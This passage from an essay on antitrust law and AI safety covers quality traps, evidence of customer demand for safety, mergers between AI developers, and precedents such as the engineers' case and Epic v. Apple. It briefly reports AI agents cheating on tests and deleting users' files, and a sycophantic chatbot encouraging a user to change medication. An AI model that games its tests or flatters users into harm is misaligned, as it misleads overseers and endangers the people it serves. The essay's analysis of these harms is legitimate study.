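Better certification helps only to the extent that more users come to understand it or it becomes cheaper to provide. A minimum standard works even if users are uninformed, but it makes both firms pay to build the reliable system. In the example, it would be worthwhile only if building the system cost each firm less than $4.50 per user in the market. It would also take away cheap, fast tools from people who can easily check the output or don't mind errors. Liability also works when users are uninformed, because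 it makes the unreliable system more expensive to sell. Zhang and colleagues favour combining these measures, for instance by reducing the liability of firms that pass an audit.

The assumption that uninformed users ignore reliability completely is probably too strong. Real users may trust a brand or rely on an employer's security department that can read the certificate. The model has only one round of competition, so no firm can build a reputation. Zhang and colleagues reply that reputations form slowly when users can't recognize errors. The paper contains no market data, so it explains how a trap could arise but is not evidence that AI developers are in one.

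If they are in one, antitrust can do little about it. A merger between the two unreliable firms in the example would not reduce competition on reliability, because there was none. An economist who estimated the value of reliability from what people paid would also underestimate it, at an average of $3 instead of $12.

### Evidence of demand

Business customers have more to lose than most individuals and can hire people to test what they buy. Zhang and colleagues write that these customers often require supplier audits or certification before buying. They also note that the buyer, the user and the person harmed are often different people. For example, a purchasing department might choose the cheaper agent, and the engineers would then have to restore files it deleted.

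Little public evidence isolates the effect of safety on what businesses buy. According to 9to5Mac, Anthropic spent years focusing on businesses and developers while its research helped make it a "responsibility reference" for the industry. That is consistent with businesses paying for safety, but they may simply have liked how well Claude writes code. Better evidence would come from tenders that award points for safety, contracts that charge more for a lower failure rate, or customers who changed supplier after a bad test result.

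Researchers could isolate how much people would pay for safety by having them choose between AI subscriptions that differ only in price and in the risk of losing their files, much as Dutch researchers asked shoppers about chicken welfare. Polls on whether people want AI to be safe are less useful because respondents give up nothing by saying yes.

The most dramatic shift of customers came in early 2026, after Anthropic refused to loosen its safeguards on military use of Claude. On Friday 27 February the Trump administration ordered government agencies to stop using Claude and designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. OpenAI took over the Pentagon work, in a deal worth up to $200 million. On Saturday Claude became the most downloaded app in the United States, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). Sensor Tower (2026), which tracks app use,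 found that US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295 per cent from Friday to Saturday, compared with an average daily change of 9 per cent over the previous 30 days.

Claude had been rising in Apple's US App Store for weeks before it overtook ChatGPT. It stood at number 131 at the end of January, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *Claude climbs to No. 1 on App Store* (2026). It first reached the top ten on 13 February, after a Super Bowl advertising campaign that attacked OpenAI's decision to put ads in ChatGPT. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*, treated the later shift to Claude as a protest against OpenAI's contract, and the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) similarly saw consumers siding with Anthropic. Invezz's *ChatGPT uninstalls surge as OpenAI defence deal fuels app backlash* (2026) quotes an estimate by Similarweb, another data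 company, that Claude's US downloads that week were about 20 times their January level. Similarweb cautioned that political concerns may not have been the only cause.

Anthropic said its paid subscriptions had more than doubled since the start of the year, which would be better evidence of willingness to pay than downloads of a free app. However, that period includes both the advertising campaign and the dispute.

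An advertising campaign from almost three weeks earlier does not easily explain the sudden jump in uninstalls, so the dispute itself very likely led customers to switch. Separating customers' concern for safety from their politics is much harder. The disputed safeguards restricted what the military could do with Claude but made the app no safer for someone planning a holiday. President Trump had called Anthropic a "Radical Left AI company", so some people may have switched to show their opposition to him. Others may have objected to any work for the Pentagon, whatever the safeguards.

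Why customers leave a developer matters less to an antitrust plaintiff than what their leaving encourages developers to do. Customers who leave over a public dispute give developers a reason to be seen taking a stand, but little reason to spend more on tests those customers will never hear about.

### Safeguards that some buyers dislike

The Pentagon was also a customer, and it stopped buying from Anthropic because of a safeguard. It regarded Anthropic's restrictions as a defect in the product, whatever terms it got from OpenAI. Buyers with more ordinary needs can have the same complaint.

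Anthropic has built this difference in tastes into its products. On 9 November 2026 it released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Mythos is for organizations in cybersecurity or biomedical research, which have to apply for it.

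Some businesses hire a security company to find weaknesses in their computer systems before criminals do. The company's staff ask an AI model for the same things a criminal would, so a safeguard that can't tell them apart will block some honest work. In the buyer's surplus, v(q, s) − p, capability q is the same for both products, but for this company v falls as the safeguards get stronger. If Fable is worth $300 a month to the company and Mythos $500, Fable's extra safeguards reduce its value to the company by $200 a month. The company's valuation doesn't include the protection those safeguards also give a hospital against attack.

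The safeguards may be blocking substantial hacking ability. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a test in which both OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. AISI had switched off the models' cybersecurity safeguards and warns that the results don't reflect how the models perform with safeguards on, as in public use. The hospital may therefore be protected by the same safeguards that the security company would pay to remove.

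Most customers never ask for help breaking into a network, so safeguards that block such requests hardly affect them. Some customers may value these safeguards because they worry about their own liability or don't want to support a supplier whose product helps criminals. But it would be hard to show that the average buyer considers safeguards against attacks on strangers an improvement worth paying for.

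Selling two versions reduces the conflict. The security company can get Mythos if Anthropic approves its application, while anonymous customers get Fable. If developers agreed on a common safeguard and defended it in court, a plaintiff could cite Anthropic's arrangement as a less restrictive way to protect third parties, because Anthropic screens the customers who want the dangerous capabilities instead of withholding those capabilities from everyone.

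### Whether rivalry raises safety

In *Digital Platform Safety and The Problem of Variable Costs*, O'Grady and Scott Morton (2025) treat safety as part of quality and blame poor safety on monopoly. They argue that a dominant platform can let safety decline because dissatisfied users have nowhere to go. By contrast, if Coca-Cola announced that it had stopped testing its drinks for safety, people would switch to Pepsi. O'Grady and Scott Morton write that only monopoly power allowed Meta to announce in January 2025 that it would end third-party fact-checking in the United States.

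That example is less convincing now that the FTC has lost its monopoly case against Meta. If the court was right, Meta cut back on safety despite having competitors.

O'Grady and Scott Morton's argument about costs applies more easily to AI. A platform pays for software once, however many people use it, but has to hire more human moderators as it grows. They therefore expect platforms to prefer automated safety measures and to resist the ones that need people. Testing an AI model before release is mostly a one-off cost, whereas having staff review suspicious conversations costs more with every new user. A large developer might then test its models thoroughly but monitor their use poorly.

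O'Grady and Scott Morton accept that competition produces the right quality only when consumers can judge it, and they think users of digital platforms often can't. They propose a regulator with minimum safety standards, like those for cars.

Maurice Stucke, a law professor, argues in the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *AI, Antitrust & Privacy* that competition becomes "toxic" when companies make money in ways that conflict with their users' interests. Stucke's main example is advertising based on people's behaviour. The UK competition authority found that publishers who give it up earn about 70 per cent less, so a publisher that respects privacy is at a disadvantage. A new competitor in such a market is another company trying to learn as much as possible about its users and keep them online.

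Stucke expects the same of AI and mentions an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model that made it noticeably more sycophantic (too eager to please). Stucke describes a case in which ChatGPT encouraged a user to stop taking sleeping pills and anti-anxiety medication and to take more ketamine. Users may well prefer a chatbot that agrees with them, which would give rival developers a reason to supply one. But the example doesn't show that competition caused the problem, and OpenAI's description of it as a "blind spot" suggests a mistake.

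Stucke's argument is strongest for chatbots that earn money from ads. It is weaker for coding agents, because the businesses that pay for them will cancel if the agents do bad work. Rivalry can help even with ads, as when Anthropic tried to win customers with a Super Bowl campaign attacking ads in ChatGPT. O'Grady and Scott Morton say a monopolist escapes this kind of pressure.

Zhang and colleagues conclude from their model that making it easier to switch supplier won't necessarily improve reliability, because firms may compete harder on speed and price instead. Claude Opus 5.5 cheats less than Claude Opus 5, and Google's Gemini 4 models cheat far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash, but it's unclear whether competition caused these improvements. Developers may have been responding to each other, or they may just have learned how to train better agents. To show that competition was the cause, one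 would have to see one developer improve and others follow, as search engines once did when they shortened how long they kept user data.

Even if every customer knows exactly how safe each product is, a firm may still choose the wrong level of safety. The economist Michael Spence showed why in *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation* (1975). A firm that charges everyone the same price has to set it low enough to keep its marginal buyer, the one who would leave if the price rose slightly. It can therefore raise its price for an improvement only by what the improvement is worth to that buyer, even if others value it far more.

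In symbols, let P(x, s) be the price at which a developer can sell x subscriptions to a product with safety s. A small increase in safety raises its revenue by

x · ∂P/∂s

where ∂P/∂s is the marginal buyer's valuation of the increase. The benefit to all buyers together is x times the average valuation. The developer compares its added revenue with the cost of the improvement, so it will supply too little safety if the marginal buyer cares less about it than the average one.

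For example, suppose extra testing of a file-handling agent costs $3 per subscriber. The testing is worth $8 to the average subscriber, who keeps important work on the computer, but only $1 to the marginal subscriber, who uses the agent to sort holiday photographs. The developer can raise the price by only $1 without losing the marginal subscriber, so it would lose $2 on every subscription by testing and decides not to. The average subscriber misses out on a net gain of $5.

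A developer may also make its agent more cautious than most of its customers would like, if the marginal buyers are hospitals that will subscribe only to a very cautious one. Predicting how a loss of competition will affect safety therefore requires knowing which customers the developer is in danger of losing.

### A merger that removes a safe developer

Suppose Swift, a large developer of coding agents, wants to buy Steady, a smaller rival whose agents rarely delete files. Swift could save $1 million a month by skipping a round of tests, but the extra deletions would drive away 100,000 subscribers. Each subscriber brings in $15 of profit a month, so Swift keeps testing to avoid losing $1.5 million a month.

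Now suppose that 60,000 of those subscribers would move to Steady. After the merger, the combined company would still earn $15 a month from each of them. It would lose only the $600,000 a month that the other 40,000 pay, so skipping the tests would be profitable. In Spence's terms, many of the customers who care most about safety are no longer marginal, because the company keeps their money whichever of its two products they choose.

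The result depends on customers learning about the added risk. If only a quarter of the 100,000 did, skipping the tests would have cost Swift just $375,000 before the merger, so it would already have skipped them. The merger could still make Steady's product worse, but it wouldn't have caused Swift's poor testing.

An agency that wanted to block the deal because of safety would need evidence on several points:

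1. **What customers knew.** The agency could ask whether they consulted test results such as Gray Swan's, and whether they understood them. For large customers it could look at their own trials of the two agents.
2. **Where customers went.** Records of lost sales and cancellations might show people moving from Swift to Steady after an incident. For safeguards that protect strangers, the agency might find no such movement, or find customers leaving Steady because its agent refused too many requests.
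3. **How the companies responded to each other.** An internal message saying that Swift delayed a release because Steady had published better results would be valuable. Two companies that both happened to improve would prove little.
4. **What the merged company would do.** The agency would want the cost of each company's testing, and any plans to combine their safety teams or stop selling Steady's agent.
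5. **Who else could take Steady's place.** In the December 2026 results, the seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Customers who wanted a low rate had few suppliers to choose from, although a single new release could change that.
6. **What customers would gain.** Lower prices or better capabilities might make up for some loss of safety, and Steady's methods might make Swift's agents safer.

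That last possibility could be the companies' best defence. If Swift has ten million subscribers and Steady's methods cut each subscriber's monthly risk of a deletion from 3 per cent to 2.5 per cent, that prevents 50,000 deletions a month. If Steady has one million subscribers and each one's risk rises from 1 per cent to 3 per cent, that adds 20,000. Users as a whole would be safer. The agency would still have to ask whether Swift could have licensed Steady's methods without buying the company.

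## The engineers' ban on competitive bidding

Rivals that agree to limit competition without merging may want to defend the agreement on safety grounds. The leading US decision on this defence is National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978). The Supreme Court held that engineers could not defend a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that such bidding endangered the public. The expert who objected on the Chamber of Commerce's panel was thinking of this case.

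### The rule and the defence

The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) had 69,000 members, about 12,000 of whom were consulting engineers. Its code of ethics, as amended in July 1964, forbade members to give a prospective client any figure that would let the client compare engineers by price. The client had to choose an engineer based on background and reputation, and only then negotiate a fee. If they couldn't agree, the client could start again with another engineer. If a client insisted on seeing a price first, the engineer had to withdraw.

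The government sued in 1972 under Section 1 of the Sherman Act. The society admitted the essential facts but argued that price competition led to bad engineering. It said that finding the most economical design takes expensive testing and calculation, so engineers who had to bid low would skip that work and specify a wasteful design. It also said that clients would hire the lowest bidder regardless of ability, which would endanger the public.

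The argument about waste is plausible. Engineering fees were about 5 per cent of construction costs, so the fee for a $10 million building would be around $500,000. A bidder who cut that by a fifth would save the client $100,000. If the hurried design then added 2 per cent to the other $9.5 million, the client would pay $190,000 more, for a net loss of $90,000. But the client bears that loss and can weigh the risk before hiring anyone, whereas an unsafe design also endangers people who had no part in hiring the engineer.

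The society's exceptions to the ban weakened its safety argument. Until 1968, its "When-in-Rome" clause let members bid for work in foreign countries that required or practised bidding, although bad designs are just as dangerous there. From 1972, it allowed price quotations for some work, such as research and development.

### Why the Court refused to weigh safety

The trial judge had made no finding on whether competition produced dangerous work, and the Supreme Court took the case to decide whether the judge should have. Five of the eight justices who took part agreed that the answer made no difference. Justice Stevens wrote for them that the rule of reason, despite its name, does not allow every reasonable argument for a restraint. A court asks only whether the restraint promotes or suppresses competition. Congress has already decided that competition is in the public interest, and an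 industry that believes it should be an exception can ask Congress for an exemption, as farmers' cooperatives and insurers had done.

The society also helped to prove the government's case by arguing that its ban on bidding protected the quality of engineering. The ban could do that only by keeping fees up, which meant restraining price competition.

Stevens then wrote that the Sherman Act assumes competition is good for "all elements of a bargain -- quality, service, safety, and durability", not just price. There might be occasional exceptions, but the statute does not let a court ask whether competition is good or bad. The Court counted safety as part of what the buyer gets, so it would not accept safety as a ground for suppressing competition. A plaintiff who claims that a restraint made a product less safe can also quote Stevens's sentence on the elements of a bargain.

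None of this requires anyone to buy or sell on price. Stevens accepted that a client could reasonably care more about quality, including the safety of the finished structure, than about saving money. An engineer could also decline to quote a fee before understanding the job. Congress had told federal agencies to hire engineers much as the society wanted. But one buyer's preference does not entitle sellers to impose it on every other buyer. By the same logic, a hospital may refuse to buy an AI agent with poor test results, and a developer may decide alone to hold back a model. Developers who promise each other to hold back, however, are in the same position as the engineers.

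Justices Blackmun and Rehnquist agreed that the ban was illegal but wanted to leave open whether a profession could ever justify a rule by benefits other than competition. They worried that the majority's reasoning could threaten useful rules, such as minimum standards of competence, that also keep some people out of a profession. Even if quality could justify some restrictions, they thought this ban was much too broad, because it also applied when a client had given several engineers complete information about the project.

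NSPE's *Engineering Ethics and Antitrust Law* (2025) reports that the society deleted the ban from its code, and describes the ruling as an application of the per se rule. The opinion is less clear about which rule the Court applied. The Court wrote that the ban was "not price-fixing as such", but that nobody needed an elaborate study of the industry to see its effect. It also spent most of its analysis on what counts under the rule of reason. A defendant whose only argument is public safety would lose under either rule, but the choice matters to a defendant with an argument about competition, because a court would consider that argument only under the rule of reason.

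### The people under the bridge

The Court reasoned that competition improves safety because buyers have a "free opportunity to select among alternative offers". But someone who drives under a bridge did not select its engineer. Stevens recognized that cars, drugs, aircraft parts and countless other goods can seriously harm "the public at large" if defectively made, but he did not argue that competition protects people who had no choice of supplier. He rejected exceptions for dangerous goods because they would amount to repealing the Sherman Act, and because judges cannot protect the public indirectly "by conferring monopoly privileges on the manufacturers".

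This argument is about who should decide, so evidence about safety doesn't rebut it. Even if an economist proved that price competition made bridges more dangerous to strangers, the engineers would have no defence. A plaintiff challenging a merger between engineering firms would also have trouble if the merger made bridges more dangerous only to strangers. The passage about the elements of a bargain would be little help, because the strangers made no bargain. The safety of third parties therefore seems to count for less than the safety of users, whichever side raises it.

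Clients can take strangers' safety into account when they bargain with engineers if they have to pay for accidents. Suppose a more careful bridge design costs an extra $200,000 and reduces the chance of a collapse over the bridge's life from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. A collapse would cost the owner $50 million and do $400 million of harm to other people. The careful design therefore reduces the owner's expected loss by $45,000 and everyone else's by $360,000. An owner who is liable for the whole loss will buy it, but one who doesn't have to compensate anyone will refuse it, even though its total expected benefit is about twice its extra cost.

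The ban on bidding would not have changed the first owner's mind. Engineers would have competed on reputation instead of price, and they would have earned that reputation by pleasing owners. Higher fees would have let them afford a more careful design but given them no new reason to produce one. AI developers who agreed on a minimum price to fund safety research would face the same objection, even before a court condemned the agreement as price fixing.

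### Dentists and x-rays

In the 1970s dental insurers tried to save money by paying only for the cheapest adequate treatment, and they asked dentists to send x-rays with each claim. The Indiana Federation of Dentists forbade its members to send them. It had fewer than 100 members, but they included nearly all the dental specialists around the town of Anderson. Although one of its founders had earlier told dentists that "the name of the game is money", the federation said it was protecting quality of care. It argued that x-rays alone are a poor basis for diagnosis, so insurers who relied on them would refuse to pay for treatment that patients needed.

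In *F.T.C. v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected this defence. The Court treated it as a repeat of the engineers' argument that customers who get the information they want will make "unwise and even dangerous choices". It added that refusing to compete over the services in a package harms buyers just as refusing to compete over price does. An agreement between AI developers to withhold their agents' failure rates from customers would be a close parallel.

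In this case the insurer chose what to pay for, but the patient would suffer from a bad choice. The Court answered that insurers compete for patients, employers and unions, and must convince them that their coverage is adequate. O'Keefe (2021), in *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation*, quotes the antitrust scholars Einer Elhauge and Damien Geradin, who find this more debatable because an insurer can also raise its profits by misusing x-rays to deny valid claims. A patient can at least complain to an employer, who can change insurer, but the driver under the bridge has no customer of the engineer to complain to.

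The federation also lost on the facts because it had no evidence that insurers' decisions had harmed any patient. In discussing that evidence, the Court wrote that its conclusion would hold "even if" concern for patients could sometimes justify such a restraint, which leaves that possibility slightly open. The Court was firmer that competitors may not collude to stop a practice merely because it is illegal. AI developers therefore could not justify boycotting a reckless rival just by pointing to a safety statute the rival had broken.

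### The patient-care defence

Doctors came closer to getting courts to accept a safety defence. The American Medical Association (AMA) had an ethics rule that doctors should practise on a scientific basis and not associate professionally with anyone who didn't. In 1966 the AMA declared chiropractic, which treats patients mainly by manipulating the spine, an "unscientific cult". The rule then barred doctors from referring patients to chiropractors or accepting referrals from them, and a hospital that let chiropractors use its facilities risked losing its accreditation. Chester Wilk and other chiropractors sued in 1976, and a jury found for the doctors.

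The Seventh Circuit's *Wilk v. American Medical Association* (1983), from the federal appeals court in Chicago, gave the chiropractors a new trial. The judges distinguished three possible motives for the boycott: making money, protecting the public from chiropractic in general, and refusing to risk the lives of one's own patients by sharing their care with people who did not respect scientific method. Only concern for their own patients could support a defence. The Seventh Circuit's *Wilk v. American Medical Association* (1990) restates what the doctors then had to prove:

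1. They genuinely cared about scientific method in treating each person with whom they had a doctor-patient relationship.
2. Their concern was objectively reasonable.
3. It was the dominant motive for the rule and for what they did to carry it out.
4. They could not have satisfied it adequately in a way that restricted competition less.

At the second trial, the judge accepted that the AMA's concern was genuine and dominant but found against it on the other two points. The AMA's Committee on Quackery had evidence that chiropractors did better than doctors with some problems, such as back injuries, but its members were not open-minded about it. The AMA also presented no evidence that alternatives such as public education would have been inadequate. The appeals court affirmed in 1990. It noted that later Supreme Court decisions might have undermined the patient-care defence, but it didn't need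 to decide the question because the AMA had lost anyway.

An AI developer might adapt the defence to its own customers, although courts may be unwilling to extend it beyond medicine. It would be a poor fit for safeguards that protect strangers, because its conditions refer to a doctor's own patients and the 1983 decision ruled out a "generalized public interest motive".

The requirement that the concern be reasonable would also be hard to meet for long. The AMA boycotted chiropractors until 1980, and its own evidence suggested that shunning the whole profession had at some point stopped being reasonable. AI models change much faster than chiropractic, so an agreement not to build some kind of model would need frequent review.

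### What makes a safety standard acceptable

Courts are more tolerant when an industry body sets a safety standard. In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court recognized that a product standard is implicitly an agreement not to make or buy certain products. But in a passage that O'Keefe quotes, it added that safety standards can have "significant procompetitive advantages" if they rest on objective expert judgment and the procedure for setting them prevents members with an interest in stifling competition from biasing the result. Most lower courts had therefore judged such standards under the rule of reason. O'Keefe points out that the Court's remarks were not necessary to the decision, so they carry less authority than a holding.

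A standard can help competition in a way that the engineers' ban could not, since the ban hid prices from clients who wanted to compare them. With a standard for AI agents, buyers could know that every certified agent had passed the same test for deleting files, which they can't check for themselves, and developers could still compete on price and everything else. But if the largest developers wrote the test around their own methods, or made it too expensive for smaller rivals to pass, the standard would look much more like a way to keep rivals out.

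Some standards that benefit users would also protect people who don't use the product. Developers could defend a standard for resisting prompt injection, for instance, by its benefit to users alone. A standard for refusing to help with biological weapons offers the ordinary user very little, but developers could still argue that it needs no justification because it doesn't harm competition. That may be true if the standard is a cheap test that every serious developer can pass.

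A footnote in the engineers' case supports this approach. The U.S. Supreme Court noted that courts had upheld safety-related marketing restrictions that had no anticompetitive effect and reasonably served the seller's main purpose of protecting the public or avoiding liability. Protecting the public can therefore be a lawful purpose when the restriction doesn't reduce competition. The footnote concerns sellers' restrictions on their own products, which courts generally treat more leniently than agreements between rivals. Apple later succeeded in defending its App Store rules on security grounds.

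### A professional rule against building unsafe AI

O'Keefe uses these cases to argue that AI engineers could adopt an ethics rule against building unsafe AI. The claim is modest: there is a plausible argument for judging such a rule under the rule of reason instead of condemning it per se. O'Keefe does not argue that the rule would then survive. To get that far, it would have to meet three conditions:

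1. A professional body adopts it.
2. It does not directly affect price or the level of output.
3. It tries to correct a market failure, such as clients knowing less than the professionals they hire.

The third condition comes mainly from California Dental Association v. FTC (1999), which concerned a dentists' association that restricted advertisements promising low prices. The Supreme Court held that the restrictions deserved a full inquiry because patients find it hard to judge dental work. For example, a filling may fail because the dentist was careless or because the patient bit on "a very tough walnut". In the previous section's terms, the quality of dental work is partly a credence attribute. O'Keefe argues that AI is similar because engineers know far better than their clients whether a system is safe.

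The Court said in 1978 that engineering is a learned profession, so a professional body seems possible. But executives at a few companies decide which frontier models to build and release. If those companies backed the rule, a court might well treat it as an agreement among them. O'Keefe suggests that the engineers arguably have no financial interest in the rule, but engineers who own shares in their employers would have one.

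The condition about output is weaker still. O'Keefe reads "level of output" as a level above zero, so that refusing to make a dangerous product differs from making less of it to raise the price. That reading works for a product that nobody should sell, but less well if "unsafe" covers the next generation of models, as it might in a coordinated AI pause. The developers would keep selling their existing models without competition from newer ones, which could be very profitable. O'Keefe leaves "unsafe AI" undefined because people disagree about it, but a court would need a definition to know what the engineers had agreed not to sell.

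O'Keefe also accepts that the risk unsafe AI poses to the public cannot satisfy the market-failure condition, because the benefits that justify the rule have to go to consumers. People who want the rule mainly to prevent a catastrophe would therefore have to defend it in court by showing how it benefits the developers' customers.

O'Keefe's preferred comparison is medical ethics, but the engineers' own code offers another. The society still tells its members to put the safety, health and welfare of the public first. Its ethics board has advised that a computer engineer may not write software that understates the pollution from power plants, a rule plainly for the benefit of third parties. O'Keefe knew of no antitrust challenge to engineering ethics rules other than the 1978 case and took this as a sign that safety rules are fairly secure.

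That record needs some correction. The American Society of Civil Engineers has itself had two encounters with federal antitrust law, and ASCE (2020) says countless other associations have faced enforcement over their ethics codes. But it describes those cases as being about provisions that divided markets, limited competition or restricted price advertising, so O'Keefe's inference may still hold for rules that only address unsafe work.

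Guidance from the NSPE's ethics board illustrates the difference. An engineer may lose money on a job, but it is unethical to cut fees so far that the result is "incompetent and dangerous service". A rule like that prohibits dangerous work but allows a low bid if the engineer can still do the job properly.

### Curing a market failure

A defender of O'Keefe's rule could reply that the 1978 ruling bars only the claim that competition itself is harmful. Correcting a market failure makes competition work better, so the ruling would not apply.

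Parts of the opinion support this reply. Stevens wrote that ethical norms may "regulate and promote" competition, and he called deception a proper subject for an ethics rule. The Court also approved of letting the society ask the trial court to allow a narrower guideline against deceptively low bids. The distinction is economically sound because choosing among offers makes products safer only if buyers can tell the offers apart, which the subscriber with the file-deleting agent could not do.

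But the engineers had made much the same argument. They said low bids were deceptive because nobody could know in advance everything a project would involve. The AMA later argued explicitly in economic terms that patients can't judge the quality of care, and that by shunning chiropractors, doctors assured patients that their own treatments were scientific. The Seventh Circuit found this "not unpersuasive in the abstract" but rejected it because the AMA had set out to destroy a competitor and its expert had no studies to support the theory. The expert had testified that nobody could do such a study. O'Keefe concedes that correcting a market failure is not generally a sufficient excuse, citing a 1941 case that dress manufacturers lost over their boycott of shops that bought copied designs.

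So a defendant has to show that the rule cures the failure, and how the rule does so matters. A rule requiring developers to publish deletion rates measured in the same way helps buyers choose, while a ban on selling agents with rates above a certain level makes the choice for them. In the dentists' case, the U.S. Supreme Court wrote that even if the x-rays had been useless to insurers, the dentists could not have decided on their customers' behalf that the x-rays were unnecessary.

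This preference for information may sometimes be bad economics. Developers could argue that their market is in the quality trap that Zhang and colleagues describe, and that only an agreed minimum would get it out. But they would need evidence that buyers had ignored or misread the published results.

The reply does not extend to third-party safety, although economists also count harm to strangers as a market failure. Fully informed buyers would accept a delay for testing if the work it saved them was worth more than getting the new capability sooner, so an agreement to test for longer would give them what they would have chosen if they had known the risk. But if the testing protects only strangers, fully informed buyers who care only about their own interests will still refuse it. Rival developers who skip the testing are then giving their customers what they want. Objecting to that means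 saying that competition itself is harmful, an argument the Court refused to consider from the engineers.

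## Apple's security defence in Epic v. Apple

The engineers lost because they had agreed with one another not to compete on price. A company that limits competition only around its own product is more likely to succeed with a safety defence. Apple succeeded with one when Epic Games, maker of the video game Fortnite, challenged its control over iPhone apps.

Other companies can write apps for the iPhone, but only under Apple's standard contract. They may distribute apps only through the App Store, after Apple reviews them. They must also use Apple's payment system for in-app purchases, from which Apple usually takes 30 per cent. Epic wanted to run its own store on the iPhone, as it did on computers, where it charged 12 per cent. After Apple refused in 2020, Epic switched on hidden code in Fortnite that let players pay Epic directly. Apple removed the game the same day, and Epic sued under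 sections 1 and 2 of the Sherman Act.

Epic argued that Apple's restrictions kept out competing app stores and payment services. Apple answered that its central review of apps protected users from malware and fraud. The US District Court for the Northern District of California (2021) rejected Epic's antitrust claims after a sixteen-day trial. On appeal, the Ninth Circuit upheld that result in *Epic Games, Inc. v. Apple, Inc* (Smith and Thomas, 2023).

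Epic won a claim under California law against Apple's rule that apps may not direct customers to other ways to pay. Constantin (2026) reported in *Supreme Court will hear Apple's appeal over App Store contempt finding* that the Supreme Court will review a finding that Apple willfully defied the 2021 order on fees. The appeal doesn't concern the security defence. By late November, 32 states and the District of Columbia had backed Epic, according to Levytam (2026) in *32 States and D.C. Back Epic in Apple's Supreme Court Appeal*.

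### What human review added

Apple scans apps for known malware, makes developers sign their code so it can trace them, and confines each app to what the user has authorized. These protections work wherever an app comes from, so Epic's security expert argued that Apple didn't need to control distribution.

App Store review adds a person who checks that the app matches its description. The district court found this important because most attacks work by tricking the user. A fake dating app can request access to someone's photos, then encrypt them and demand a ransom. The operating system can't prevent this, because the user gave permission. A human reviewer can at least question requests that don't fit the app's purpose, such as a tic-tac-toe game requesting health data.

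The former head of Apple's app review put its error rate at about 15 per cent in 2015, which the court called relatively small. Epic showed that some scams got through, but it had no evidence of how many there would have been without review. Epic's own expert agreed that letting people install anything from the web would be "absolute mayhem".

The argument for banning other app stores is weaker than the argument for reviewing apps, since other stores can review apps too. The court thought it plausible that a Disney store would screen apps more rigorously than Apple. But an attacker needs only one careless store, and a report in evidence attributed Android's higher malware rates to third-party stores.

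### Why security counted as competition

Apple needed a justification because Epic had shown harm to competition. Apple handled more than half of mobile game transactions by value and had set its 30 per cent commission "almost by accident". Its operating margin on the App Store had exceeded 75 per cent for years.

The court found that security and privacy set the iPhone apart from its competitors. In Apple's internal surveys, 50 to 62 per cent of users in most countries said these were an important part of their decision to buy an iPhone, and 76 to 89 per cent said so for an iPad. Epic's chief executive, Tim Sweeney, testified that he owned an iPhone partly for its security and privacy. The court also found that people who trusted the App Store downloaded more apps and kept more sensitive data on their phones.

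The survey figures concern security and privacy in general, not the ban on other stores, and they don't measure what anyone would pay for either. But Epic could not easily object, because one of its own experts had testified that protecting users from security threats was a procompetitive benefit, and the court noted that the witnesses all agreed on this.

On appeal, Epic argued that security was a social goal, like the public safety the engineers had invoked. Judge Smith, writing for the Ninth Circuit, held that Epic had raised this argument too late and was also wrong. Apple was competing by using security to attract customers, not asking the court to value security for its own sake. Smith quoted the Supreme Court's sentence about competition over "all elements of a bargain", and reasoned that if Epic were right, no defendant could justify a restriction by pointing to a better product.

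Unlike the engineers, Apple had made no agreement with its main competitor, Google. Someone who wanted cheaper apps and didn't mind a little less security could buy an Android phone, so Smith concluded that the restrictions increased competition between iOS and Android.

That choice is crude, because each phone combines many features with one set of app store rules. EFF (2022), a digital rights group, argued in its brief to the appeals court that consumers have different security needs and that Apple's policies stop the market from meeting them. A parent who likes the iPhone's camera but wants a stricter app store than Apple's can't get both. The choice also depends on buyers knowing about the restrictions. Epic had the burden of showing that they generally didn't, and it produced no evidence.

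Epic also objected that the harm fell on app buyers while the benefit was in the market for phones. The Supreme Court has never settled whether a benefit in one market can justify harm in another, and Smith didn't either. He relied on the finding that trust in the App Store led people to download and buy more apps, which put at least some of the benefit in the same market as the harm.

### Whether Apple could have done it another way

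Under the rule of reason, Epic could still have won by showing that a substantially less restrictive arrangement would be "virtually as effective" without costing significantly more. Its main proposal was the system Apple uses on Macs, where users can install software from anywhere but see a warning if Apple hasn't scanned it for malware. Documents showed that Apple had considered something similar for the iPhone.

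In its findings of fact, the district court seemed to agree with Epic. It wrote that Apple could review an app and then let the developer distribute it anywhere, and called such alternatives "readily achievable". It also gave little weight to testimony from Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, that Macs had a malware problem, suspecting him of "stretching the truth for the sake of the argument". But when it applied the law, the court rejected Epic's proposal because the Mac system has no human review and Epic had not worked out how to add it.

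The Ninth Circuit considered two versions of Epic's proposed alternative to Apple's ban on other app stores. It found that the version without human review would protect users less well. Judge Smith wrote that the version with human review would "clearly" be as effective for security and privacy. That version failed only because Epic hadn't explained how Apple would still collect payment for the use of its intellectual property. Apple's security defence therefore justified human review but was not enough by itself to defeat the alternative that included it.

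Apple's security argument supported the payment rule even less. Apple claimed to be good at detecting fraud because it saw so many transactions, but it handled at most 3 per cent of in-app purchases. It also claimed to verify that customers had received what they paid for, but it only asked the developer. The appeals court found the trial judge's conclusion on payment security hard to reconcile with these findings, and again relied on Apple's right to be paid.

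The American Antitrust Institute's *A Mixed Bag for Antitrust Enforcement in the Tech Space* calls the test for alternatives relatively onerous, noting that Epic failed it even though it proposed a system Apple already used. Epic and the US government also wanted the court to weigh the harms against the benefits as a final step. Smith doubted that this added anything but held that Ninth Circuit precedent required it. In most cases, he wrote, a judge need only confirm briefly that a restriction with no good alternative isn't harmful on balance. Judge Thomas dissented on the antitrust claims and would have sent them back to the trial court because the trial judge had defined the market wrongly.

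### App Tracking Transparency

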